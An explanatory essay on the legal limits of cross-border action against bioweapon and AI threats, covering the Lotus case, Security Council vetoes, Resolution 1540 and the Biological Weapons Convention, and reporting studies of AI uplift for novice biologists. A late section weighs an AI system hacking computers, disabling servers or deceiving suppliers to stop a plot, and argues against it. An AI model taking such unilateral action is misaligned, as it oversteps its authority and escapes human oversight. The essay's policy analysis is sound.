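# Cross-border enforcement against AI and bioweapon threats, and where an AI system could send a warning

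## Why some threats lie beyond any one state's lawful reach

Cross-border enforcement means stopping a crime or danger that arises in one country and threatens people in others. There is no world police force. Police, prosecutors and courts work almost entirely for single states, and their powers normally end at their state's border. This is tolerable for most crimes, because states can ask one another for help and a fugitive who escapes now may still face trial later. It works less well against a biological weapon or a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) system, because the harm could be very large, spread across borders by itself, and arrive before anyone answers a request for help.

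Suppose a man in country A plans to release a dangerous pathogen. A company in country B sells him equipment without knowing what it is for. He keeps his plans on servers in country C, and most of the people he means to kill live in country D. D has the strongest reason to stop him but has no police in A, B or C. B could hold up the shipment, but it looks like ordinary trade. C has the records, though perhaps nobody there has read them. Only A, the territorial state (the state where the dangerous activity takes place), can arrest him. A dangerous AI system could follow the same pattern, with the developers, the chip supplier, the data centre and the people at risk in four different countries.

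### Making law for conduct abroad and enforcing it there

International lawyers distinguish a state's power to make law from its power to enforce it. A parliament can make an act committed abroad a crime, but the state's enforcement jurisdiction, its power to arrest, search, seize or shut down, normally ends at its own territory unless another state consents. The classic authority for this limit is the 1927 Lotus case, which arose from a collision that sank a ship.

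On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas. The *Boz-Kourt* sank and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities asked its officer of the watch, a French lieutenant named Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, then arrested him and prosecuted him for manslaughter. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France objected that Turkey could not try a Frenchman for what he had done aboard a French ship unless a rule of international law allowed it. Turkey replied that it could hold the trial as long as no rule forbade it. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

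The Court found for Turkey in 1927, on its president's casting vote. It held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form" on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it. But it also held that a state has wide discretion, on its own territory, to apply its laws and courts to conduct abroad. The Court added that many countries' courts treat an offence as committed at home if one of its elements, and especially its effects, occurred there, even if the offender was elsewhere. The *Boz-Kourt* counted as Turkish territory for this purpose. Under the stricter view that prevails today, a state may legislate for conduct abroad only if it has some recognised link with that conduct, such as the offender's nationality or effects on its own soil. The ban on exercising power in another state's territory still stands.

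Turkey could try Demons because he had come ashore in a Turkish port. Had the *Lotus* turned back to France, Turkey could have charged him but could not have gone there to arrest him. Country D is in that position. It can make it a crime for anyone, anywhere in the world, to plot the mass killing of its residents. Before an attack, though, it would have to rely on intended effects, which goes a step beyond the *Lotus* case, where eight people had already died. D can issue a warrant but cannot send its officers into A to carry it out. B and C can each prosecute whatever part of the offence took place on their own soil.

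The Charter of the United Nations also limits what states can do. Article 2(4) forbids members to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. The Charter preserves self-defence against an armed attack, but states dispute how far this exception reaches. Lawyers disagree about whether a small raid to seize one suspect counts as force under Article 2(4), but a raid without A's consent violates A's sovereignty in any case. Article 2(7) bars the UN itself from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through enforcement measures by the Security Council, the 15-member body that alone can order all states to act against a threat to peace. People often cite Article 2(7) for the matching duty of states to keep out of one another's affairs, but that duty comes from customary law.

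### What blocks action, and when the law is at fault

The law often does not protect the man in country A. Whether it does depends on why A has failed to stop him, and only some of the five common reasons are gaps in the law.

State A may not know about him. In that case, its police have all the legal power they need and lack only information. A credible warning to the right office provides that information without any change to treaties or international bodies.

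Or A may know but be unable to act, because it has no laboratory that can identify the material, no officers with the right training, or no control over the district where he works. In that case A can invite foreign specialists in, and its consent makes their presence lawful. The law becomes an obstacle only where no government can consent, as in a country whose government has collapsed.

A's government may instead be unwilling to act. It may doubt the evidence, protect the man for political reasons, or refuse to search private premises because of a foreign tip. It may also find that he has broken no law, which is more likely with AI than with biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and holding biological weapons, but no comparable treaty bans building a dangerous AI system. Even if A breaches a treaty by failing to act, D's police gain no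 power in A. This leaves a legal gap, because only the Security Council can override A's refusal with a binding order.

The gap is widest when the territorial state is itself responsible for the threat. Any request to A's police then goes to the people responsible, and a warning to A tells them that someone has noticed. Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether the research is permitted, because the Convention allows protective research and military laboratories do it. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped several uses of its Claude models for worrying biological research. According to Barmann's *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude* (2026), one of these involved a foreign military laboratory. Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate (Slashdot, *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological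 Weapons*, 2026).

Finally, A may hold only one part of a plot that runs through several states, as in the illustration. Each government has full authority over its own piece, but that piece may look harmless by itself. No one sees all the pieces, and evidence passes too slowly between governments. A scattered plot does have a weakness that a plot in a single country lacks, because B can still stop the shipment and C can still seize the servers if A refuses to help.

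The law prevents outside enforcement where the territorial state is unwilling or guilty, and sometimes where it has no working government. In the remaining cases, states have the legal powers but lack knowledge, means or coordination. These cases can look alike from outside. A government that does not answer may be unaware, overwhelmed, reluctant or complicit. Asking it is the quickest way to find out, but would also alert it if it is complicit.

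### Four tasks: detect, verify, order, act

Stopping a threat takes four kinds of work. Someone has to notice that something may be wrong. Someone has to verify it through inspection, documents or other evidence good enough to justify a decision. Someone with authority has to issue a binding order, such as for a search, an arrest or a shutdown. Someone at the scene has to carry it out, which may require keys, handcuffs or a court officer.

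Within its own territory, a state can carry out these tasks in quick succession. Turkish police opened their inquiry aboard the *Lotus* on the day it docked, and Demons was in custody two days later. Across borders, the tasks may fall to different organisations, and one that is good at its own task may have no power to carry out the next. Anthropic's disclosures provide a small example. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a request for Claude's help with a grant application for research that would make a virus more harmful. Anthropic's systems detected and blocked the request, but the company could not verify what the applicants intended, and it could act only on its own service because it had no authority over any laboratory.

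Institutions are therefore best compared by which of the four tasks they can do, for whom, and how fast. An inspectorate that can verify but not give orders needs another body to act on its findings, while a council that can give orders but has no inspectors relies on what its members choose to tell it.

### Bostrom's argument that the gaps endanger everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known argument for treating these weaknesses as a danger to civilisation. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He argues that nuclear weapons turned out grey largely by luck, because a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. If a sheet of glass, a piece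 of metal and a battery had been enough, he argues, neither secrecy nor a ban would have worked for long.

His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The default condition has three features:

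- States cannot reliably catch an individual or small group on their own territory who is preparing something that almost everyone abhors.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the destructive few, which in a world of eight billion is over 8,000 people. The threat of punishment does not deter them. If a weapon became easy enough to make, states would have to intercept these people while they were still preparing, which calls for far stronger preventive policing than any state has now. Good policing in most countries would still not be enough. If a single malicious use could start a pandemic that kills billions, one state that declined to police its territory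 would leave everyone exposed. Bostrom points out that such a state might be well governed in every other way and decline because its constitution protects privacy. Something must then be able to compel that state, and this is what he means by global governance. In the terms used above, weak policing leaves the territorial state unaware or unable, and weak global governance leaves other states with no way to compel it when it is unwilling or guilty.

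Bostrom takes this argument as far as imagining a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones that AI monitors around the clock. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, which the whole world could afford. He does not recommend it outright. He regards the hypothesis as an open question and offers the argument as one reason for stronger policing and governance, to be weighed against others that he does not assess. Both the black ball and the one-in-a-million figure are assumptions.

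The most serious objection is that a world government could itself be dangerous. Maxwell Tabarrok observes in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* that states caused the events that came closest to Bostrom's threshold: the Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of humanity, and the Khmer Rouge, by his figures, executed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's people. A world government with the powers Bostrom describes would have to stay in power, which would give it reasons to crush dissent and keep the most destructive weapons for itself. Nothing in its design would guarantee that it used its strength to reduce risk. Hobson and Corry (2023) argue in *Existential security* that measures taken in humanity's name could end up serving a dominant group of powers within the existing international hierarchy. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that heavy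 surveillance might create more of the would-be destroyers it is meant to catch, though this is a conjecture, which he illustrates with a character from a novel.

The objection is strong against a single authority that watches everyone and commands its own force, but much weaker against bodies with narrow mandates over a few dangerous technologies. Tabarrok grants this, noting that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons technology, and he thinks a moderate increase in policing risky technologies could do some good. The remaining practical question is how much limited institutions can do without the Panopticon.

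### AI and the barrier to biological weapons

The urgency of that question depends partly on how much easier AI makes it to build biological weapons, and evidence published in 2026 suggests that the barrier is falling but has not gone. The largest public trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that together model the making of a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading AI models of the time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference in how many completed the core sequence (5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group), although the AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants'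 chats and notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice at a planning stage that takes no manual skill. Only 29 of the 77 people in the AI group carried a workable plan into the main cloning task, and 12 of them succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find a larger effect. The effect is already large on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone, and that they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score to compare. Novices may not be the people who gain most, since the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with some university biology can ask better questions and judge the answers. In October the head of MI5,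 Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could change the biological weapons threat. *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the warning alongside a UK AI Security Institute finding that models now answer biology questions better but still struggle to carry a design task through from start to finish.

### An AI system that warns and leaves force to others

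AI systems may also be among the first to notice a plot, because plotters use them. One proposal is that such a system should warn human institutions and never use force itself. It would not break into the man's computer, disable the servers in country C or trick the supplier in country B. Part of the case for this restraint is legal, since even a foreign government could not lawfully shut down a machine abroad without consent. Part of it is the risk of error. Anthropic's staff could not tell whether the research they had stopped was legitimate, and a system that sees one conversation will often know less than they did. The objection to Bostrom's world government also applies to a machine that polices the world on its own judgement. The system's remaining task is routing, which means choosing who gets a warning and in what order. Present practice is some way from this. Gounder (2026), in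 *Anthropic report*, counts five biological cases in the company's disclosures and stresses that the company blocked them voluntarily. People at the company made the disclosures, and the rules on when a developer must tell anyone outside are still limited. The sender of a warning also cannot control what the recipient does next. In 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the danger of a nuclear chain reaction, and the United States government, as Bostrom recalls, responded by building the bomb.

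## The Security Council: how it can order action and how a veto stops it

If the government of country A refuses to arrest the man with the pathogen, only the Security Council can order it to. The UN's members agreed in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives that duty priority over their other treaties. Ten of the Council's 15 members serve two-year terms. The other five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and each can veto a decision by voting against it. Whether country D can get the Council to order the arrest therefore depends largely on A's relations with those five.

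### Getting a warning in front of the Council

Security Council action can begin with a letter. Article 35 of the UN Charter lets any UN member, including one without a seat on the Council, alert it to a situation that could endanger international peace, and the Council's president must then call a meeting. Article 99 lets the UN Secretary-General do the same with any matter they believe may threaten peace and security. The Article 99 route is useful when no government wants to make the accusation itself, or when the evidence comes from scientists or a company.

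Secretaries-General have seldom used Article 99, and it has not always led to action. On 13 July 1960 Dag Hammarskjöld called a Council meeting on the Congo, where Belgian troops had intervened soon after independence. Members agreed overnight to send a UN force, and its first soldiers landed on 15 July. António Guterres invoked the article on 6 December 2023 to press for a ceasefire in Gaza. Two days later the United States vetoed a draft resolution demanding one.

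Private individuals, companies and AI systems have no right to bring anything to the Council. The UN Secretariat circulates a list of letters from individuals and organisations, but only those about matters already before the Council, and members must request a copy to read one. The Council can also invite anyone it considers competent to brief it, as it did when a co-founder of Anthropic spoke at its first meeting on AI in July 2023. A government or the Secretary-General would therefore have to bring an urgent private warning to the Council.

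A single permanent member cannot keep a subject off the agenda, because the veto does not apply to procedural questions, which nine votes settle. Russia tried on 9 June 2026, when it asked for a vote on whether to hold a briefing about sanctions on Iran, arguing that the Council no longer had the matter before it. The briefing went ahead, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). But a permanent member can block the Council from investigating a threat as well as from acting on it. At the UN's founding conference in 1945, the great powers declared that the veto should cover investigations because they could start a chain of events ending in enforcement.

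Secrets are also hard to keep at the Council. Members can consult in private first, but when the Council discusses a dispute, the Charter requires it to invite any state that is party to the dispute. If A's government is running the weapons programme, it may learn of the accusation in time to move the evidence.

### From a finding to sanctions or force

Before the Council can coerce anyone, it must find under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter defines none of these terms and sets no standard of proof. Members have read "threat" broadly. In September 2014 they applied it to the Ebola outbreak in Africa, which was not deliberate. A covert biological weapon would easily qualify as a threat. Article 39 would also allow members to make the same finding about a dangerous AI system, if enough of them agreed.

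Article 41 then allows measures short of armed force. The Council could order every state to freeze the money that funds A's laboratory, stop selling it equipment or cut A's transport and communications links. It could also ban chip sales to an AI developer. If these measures would be inadequate or have already failed, Article 42 allows action by air, sea or land forces. The founders expected states to sign special agreements placing troops at the Council's disposal, but no state ever has, so the Council instead authorises willing states to use their own forces.

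Of the four tasks (detecting, verifying, ordering and acting), the Council itself mainly does the ordering. It can also create bodies to verify, and it did so on an unusual scale after Iraq's defeat in 1991. Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and created a commission of inspectors to check. Even then, Iraq denied until July 1995 that it had had an offensive biological programme. A government that had not lost a war could obstruct inspectors more easily.

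### Nine votes and no veto

A resolution on a matter of substance needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. A permanent member can let through a text it dislikes by abstaining, which does not count as a veto. Russia and China did so on 11 March 2026, when the Council condemned Iran's attacks on its Gulf neighbours by 13 votes to none, according to The Journal's *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* (2026).

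Many drafts fail without a veto because they don't get the nine votes they need. A Russian draft of October 2026, which would have extended the UN's mission in Western Sahara, received three votes in favour, one against and 11 abstentions (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). Reports sometimes call any negative vote by a permanent member a veto. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn used the word when the United States voted against a Russian draft on the Iran war, but that draft had only four votes in favour and would have failed anyway. Russia's 2022 complaint about alleged biological weapons work in Ukraine also fell short of nine votes. D would face the same difficulty with disputed evidence, even if no permanent member wanted to protect A.

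The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes, but not from votes on enforcement measures. If A is a permanent member, it can therefore veto sanctions against itself.

### How often permanent members use the veto

*Living with the Veto* (2026), by the independent research organisation Security Council Report, counts 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments from the UN's founding to the end of 2025. The Soviet Union and later Russia cast 155 of them, the United States 94, the United Kingdom 30, China 21 and France 18. The other two, from private meetings in 1953 and 1996, have not been officially attributed to any country. France and the United Kingdom have not used the veto since December 1989.

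Vetoes have become more frequent. Permanent members cast 47 vetoes on 37 drafts between 2015 and 2024, against 36 on 30 drafts in the 25 years from 1990 to 2014. The number of vetoed drafts per year tripled, from 1.2 to 3.7. Part of the rise comes from Russia protecting its ally in the Syrian civil war. Without the drafts on Syria, the rate still more than doubled, from about one a year to 2.3.

Permanent members have also vetoed drafts on weapons of mass destruction. These include a 2022 draft on sanctions against North Korea, a 2024 draft on the experts who monitored those sanctions, and another 2024 draft on such weapons in outer space.

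Vetoes blocked at least three more drafts in 2026. In February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil, largely stopped. Bahrain proposed a draft on protecting ships there. On 7 April, 11 members voted for it, Colombia and Pakistan abstained, and China and Russia vetoed it, according to UN News' *Security Council* (2026).

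The other two vetoes ended existing arrangements. On 17 September, Russia and China blocked a one-year extension for a panel of experts that monitored sanctions on Iran, again with 11 votes in favour. The sanctions remain in force (Lederer, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*). On 30 October, Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara that also had 11 votes (The Rio Times, 2026, *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11*). The draft would have closed the UN's 35-year-old mission there the following April and replaced it with a political one. Russia's own proposal to extend the mission also failed, and the mission's mandate expired the next day.

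These cases show that the effect of a veto depends on whether a measure has an expiry date. A measure with no end date continues until the Council votes to remove it, and a permanent member can veto the removal. A permanent member can also shut down a body with a one-year mandate by vetoing its renewal. The Council tends to impose sanctions without an end date and to give the people who monitor them short mandates, so a veto can end the UN's monitoring of sanctions that are still in force.

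### Drafts that never reach a vote

Counts of vetoes leave out drafts that sponsors drop or heavily rewrite because a permanent member threatens to vote no. Diplomats call this the "pocket veto". The organisation Security Council Report thinks such threats prevented meaningful action over Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan, but nobody can say how many there have been. A written record exists only if sponsors circulate their draft as a Council document, which they usually do when they expect it to pass. A threat may also be only a hint in a private conversation. Security Council Report has proposed that a university or think tank systematically collect evidence of who made each threat, how, and about what text.

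The pressure is visible in the Hormuz draft because its sponsors eventually put it to a vote. The first version would have authorised "all necessary means", the usual UN phrase for military force. The sponsors repeatedly weakened it in the hope that Russia and China would abstain (Lederer and Amiri, *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution*, 2026). They postponed a vote in early April because the text was still unacceptable to both countries (Arab News, *Bahrain postpones vote on UN resolution aimed at reopening Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Kuwait later told the General Assembly that the talks had taken nearly three weeks and six versions (United Nations, *General Assembly*, transcript, 2026). The final version only encouraged interested states to help protect shipping, but Russia and China still vetoed it.

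A sponsor with a warning about a pathogen would face the same choice between a strong text that may fail and a weak one that may pass. It would also have much less than three weeks if the man in country A were nearly ready.

### How quickly the Council can move

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The Council met within hours and adopted Resolution 660 that day, condemning the invasion and demanding immediate withdrawal. Fourteen members voted in favour and Yemen did not take part. The facts were plain, and no permanent member was willing to defend Iraq, although the Soviet Union had long armed it.

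Iraq ignored the order. The Council imposed sanctions four days later and in late November authorised force if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. After a war, Iraqi troops left Kuwait at the end of February, nearly seven months after Resolution 660. The Council had issued that resolution in less than a day but had no means of its own to enforce it.

The Council responded much more slowly to COVID-19. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March 2020. The Council adopted its first resolution on the subject, Resolution 2532, 16 weeks later, on 1 July. The United States and China had spent much of that time arguing over whether the text should mention the WHO. The resolution demanded a halt to fighting in the conflicts on the Council's agenda and called for a 90-day humanitarian pause. It did nothing to control the virus and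 imposed no sanctions.

The procedure was much the same in both years, but the level of agreement among the permanent members differed. The Council would probably decide more slowly about a secret biological weapon than it did about the invasion of Kuwait, because members would first argue about whether the weapon existed. A warning that reached the Council only days before an attack could still lead to an order in time, but only if A's own police were ready to carry it out or other states already had forces nearby.

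### Resolution 1540: an order given in advance

The Council can avoid some of this delay by making rules before a crisis. On 28 April 2004 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, a few months after the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted selling nuclear technology abroad. The resolution binds every UN member, including those outside the weapons treaties. States must not help non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must adopt and enforce laws that forbid those actors to make, acquire, possess, transport or use such weapons. States must also account for and guard dangerous materials and control their export.

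The Council has therefore already ordered Country A to make the man's project a crime and to enforce that law. If A has not done so, it has breached a Council decision. Country B must likewise control exports of the equipment he bought. The resolution is good evidence that the permanent members can agree on biological weapons, at least when the rule restrains private groups and not their own governments. It defines a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any state, which excludes an official military programme. During the negotiations several states objected that 15 governments were making law for everyone else.

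The Council also created a committee to follow up the resolution, with a mandate that runs until November 2032. The committee has the same 15 members as the Council and decides by consensus, so any member can hold up a decision. It collects reports from governments, compares their laws with what the resolution requires, and matches states that need help with states that offer it. It cannot search a laboratory, investigate a suspect, order an arrest or impose a penalty. It also has no emergency procedure for handling an urgent warning, such as one from D.

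Disputes among Council members also disrupt its committees. In June 2026, members were still negotiating who would chair the committees that year (Security Council Report, *Monthly Forecast June 2026*, 2026). They had not agreed by 19 August, when *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) attributed the delay to the dispute over Iran.

Resolution 1540 does not cover dangerous AI systems, except where someone uses one to help a non-state actor get a weapon. A similar resolution could require every state to outlaw and police particular AI activities. That would help when A cannot arrest someone because its law does not forbid what he did, though authorities in A would still have to enforce the new law.

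### Ways round a veto

Since 2022 a veto has normally led to a debate in the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote and none has a veto. Resolution 76/262, an initiative of Liechtenstein, requires the Assembly to meet within ten working days of a veto unless it is already holding an emergency session on the same situation. The Assembly kept to this timetable after three vetoes, meeting nine days after the one on Hormuz, two weeks after the one on the Iran panel and, as Le Matin's *ONU : l’Assemblée générale se réunit mardi pour discuter du recours au veto* (2026) reported, 11 days after the one on Western Sahara.

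Resolution 76/262 does not oblige a vetoing state to explain itself, though every one had chosen to speak by the time of Security Council Report's March study. It also does not oblige the Assembly to decide anything. *La Asamblea General de la ONU deja al descubierto las diferencias* (García, 2026) summarises the speeches from the first day on Western Sahara, after which the Assembly had taken no new decision on the territory. *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, conceded during the October debate on Iran that the procedure "cannot substitute" for action by the Council. The procedure's main value to D would be publicity, because whoever protected A would face a public debate about doing so within two weeks.

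An older procedure, Uniting for Peace, lets the Assembly recommend collective action when the Council is deadlocked. The Assembly created it in November 1950, when Soviet opposition had blocked the Council over Korea. Any nine Council members can refer a deadlocked matter to the Assembly, because the referral is procedural and can't be vetoed. A majority of the Assembly's members can also call a session. The session can open within 24 hours, and its recommendations need a two-thirds majority. The Council has used the procedure eight times and the Assembly five.

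The General Assembly can act quickly. On 25 February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. On 2 March, an emergency session of the Assembly deplored the invasion and demanded that Russia withdraw, but Russia did not. The Assembly can recommend sanctions, and the 1950 resolution even includes armed force among the measures it can recommend, but no state has to comply. Lawyers generally agree that the Assembly cannot authorise force that the Charter prohibits. An Assembly vote would therefore not give D's police the right to enter A.

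The Assembly has had more success with measures that willing states can carry out without the target's consent. In 2016 it set up a body to collect and preserve evidence of serious crimes in Syria for later trials. It also recommended a register of war damage in Ukraine, which the Council of Europe, a separate European organisation, established in May 2023. Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) lists both among the Assembly's main achievements on subjects where vetoes had been cast. Such bodies preserve evidence and help courts, but they cannot force a hostile government to give them access.

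States can also move a task to another treaty organisation. In 2015 the Council set up investigators to establish who was using chemical weapons in Syria, but Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate in late 2017. The members of the chemical weapons treaty then turned to their own body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), where nobody has a veto. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let it identify those responsible, and it formed an attribution team. The team has blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks and the Islamic State group for another. Syria's government refused to cooperate, and the team had no power to force it to, or to arrest or try anyone. In 2021 the treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights in the organisation. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable organisation to which its members could give such a task.

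Governments may also monitor sanctions outside any international organisation. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that had monitored sanctions on North Korea since 2009. That October, 11 countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, announced a replacement team, which publishes reports on sanctions evasion using its members' information. The team has no UN mandate and cannot require a government to answer questions. Because its members are the United States and its allies, Russia and China can dismiss its findings as partisan. But every state still has a legal duty to enforce the sanctions, so a port authority or bank that trusts the evidence can act on it at home. A similar team could monitor sanctions on Iran, whose UN panel has also gone.

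The Council can design a measure in advance so that a veto helps to enforce it. When it lifted its sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, it arranged for them to return 30 days after a complaint by a party to the deal unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, which would bring the sanctions back. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this "snapback" in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. Russia disputes their validity, and argued at the September 2026 session that the resolution behind the deal had expired in October 2025, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). A snapback can legally bind states, but the permanent members must agree to it at the start, and it is slow for an emergency.

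### The case for the veto

The great powers made the veto a condition of joining the UN. In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any member of the council could block a decision, and the United States never joined. The great powers told the founding conference in 1945 that they could not be expected to act on decisions they had not agreed to. When smaller states protested, the American senator Tom Connally told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter, and he then tore up his own copy.

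The veto also has a practical justification. The Council has no army, so other great powers would have to enforce any order against a great power. All five permanent members have nuclear weapons. Without the veto, nine smaller states could oblige the rest to act against one of the five, and the others would have to ignore the order or risk a nuclear war. This argument is especially strong for AI, because many of the leading developers are in the United States and China. An attempt by outsiders to shut down an American or Chinese data centre by force could be more dangerous than the AI system inside it. The argument is much weaker when a permanent member uses its veto to shield an ally, or when a draft resolution provides only for monitoring, as the one on the Iran panel did.

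Supporters also defend the veto as a check on rash decisions. Russia told the General Assembly in April 2026 that the Hormuz draft would have legitimised further attacks on Iran. It said other states had stretched the Council's 2011 resolution on Libya to justify far more force than members intended. It also noted that the United States and Iran announced a ceasefire shortly after the vote. China made a similar case, according to the United Nations. The timing fits their account but does not show that the veto caused the ceasefire.

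On 5 February 2003, the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Council that Iraq had mobile factories for making biological agents. The claim rested largely on an Iraqi defector's false story, and the weapons did not exist. France threatened to veto a resolution that would have opened the way to war. On 17 March, the United States, the United Kingdom and Spain abandoned their draft, which may not have had the nine votes it needed even without a veto. The United States and its allies invaded three days later without the Council's approval.

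## The Biological Weapons Convention: complaints without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. By late 2022 it had 184 states parties, according to CBW Events, which publishes Richard Guthrie's reports on the treaty's meetings. The negotiators gave it no inspectors and no organisation of its own. A government that suspects another of cheating can ask it questions, call a meeting of all the members or complain to the Security Council.

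### What the treaty bans and what it leaves to national law

Under Article I, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective, medical or other peaceful justification. The promise also covers weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed to use them for hostile purposes. Article I does not mention use, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited in war, but the members agreed in 1996 that the Convention prohibits it too.

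The ban depends on purpose and contains no list of forbidden microbes. It therefore covers pathogens that nobody had imagined in 1972, including any that an AI system helps to design. But a dangerous bacterium in a freezer is little evidence of a violation by itself, because a vaccine developer may need it and a defence laboratory may lawfully keep some to test detectors.

Article III forbids members to pass such material to anyone, or to help any state or international organisation get biological weapons. Article IV requires each member to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its control. The Convention does not itself make anyone a criminal, so if country A has joined, it must have its own law against what the man with the pathogen is doing, and its police must enforce it. But A chooses the wording, the penalties and the budget, and no treaty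 body inspects the result. Resolution 1540 repeats much of this duty and extends it to countries outside the Convention.

In Article X, members promise each other the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. When exporting countries cite Article III to refuse a sale, importing countries cite Article X to object. Members have argued about this for decades, and the dispute affects talks on almost everything else.

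### Annual declarations and a staff of four

Since 1987 the members have exchanged information every year through confidence-building measures. The forms cover high-security laboratories, defence programmes, unusual outbreaks, vaccine factories, national laws and past weapons work. At review conferences, which they hold about every five years, the members treat the exchange as a political commitment. In practice it is voluntary, because a state that sends nothing faces no penalty. No one checks whether the forms are accurate.

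In 2025, 113 states, about three-fifths of the members, submitted declarations. The public can read only 39 of them because 74 states restricted theirs, according to figures in the Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* Some governments find the forms burdensome and others may have something to hide, but a missing form is not enough to tell which reason applies.

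The Convention's only permanent staff work in the Implementation Support Unit, part of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) in Geneva. The members created the unit in 2006 with three posts and added a fourth for 2023 to 2027. The chemical weapons treaty has an organisation of about 500 people. The unit organises meetings, collects declarations and advises governments on request, but it has no authority to investigate. If an AI company sent it an urgent warning about the man in A, its officials could at most alert a government. Companies can still brief diplomats in general terms. UNODA's programme for August 2026 lists a session on AI and biological risk with speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

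### How the inspection protocol failed in 2001

The members tried to add inspections in the 1990s. In 1991 they asked government experts whether verification was technically feasible. The experts examined 21 possible measures and reported in 1993 that no single one would be enough, but some could be useful in combination. A special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding protocol.

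Progress was slow. Diplomats put square brackets around wording they have not agreed on, and a text from the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) has them around the 60-day deadline for a first declaration, the organisation that would receive it and the word "verification".

In March 2001 the group's Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise text of about 200 pages. Members would have had to declare their most relevant facilities. Staff from a new organisation would have made a limited number of visits to declared sites chosen at random, and further visits to clear up doubts about a declaration. Any member could also have requested an investigation of a suspected breach, including at an undeclared site.

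On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said that further drafting could not rescue it. The United States gave three main reasons. First, the protocol would not catch cheats, who could work at undeclared sites or clean up before a visit. Second, visitors could learn secrets about American biodefence and drug companies' products. Third, other states could use the protocol to attack export controls.

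Supporters replied that the protocol was meant to make cheating riskier and more expensive, and that no arms treaty catches every violation. They also pointed to the "managed access" rules for inspections under the chemical weapons treaty, which let a host cover equipment and papers unrelated to the inspection. American chemical companies already accepted these rules. Some critics added that the United States had pressed for fewer and weaker visits and was now rejecting the text partly because it was weak.

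The reply on trade secrets is the stronger of the two because it is based on a working system. The reply on cheating is harder to assess because nobody has tried the protocol. The protocol might have failed even with American support, since the group worked by consensus and China, Iran and several others wanted further changes, especially on export controls.

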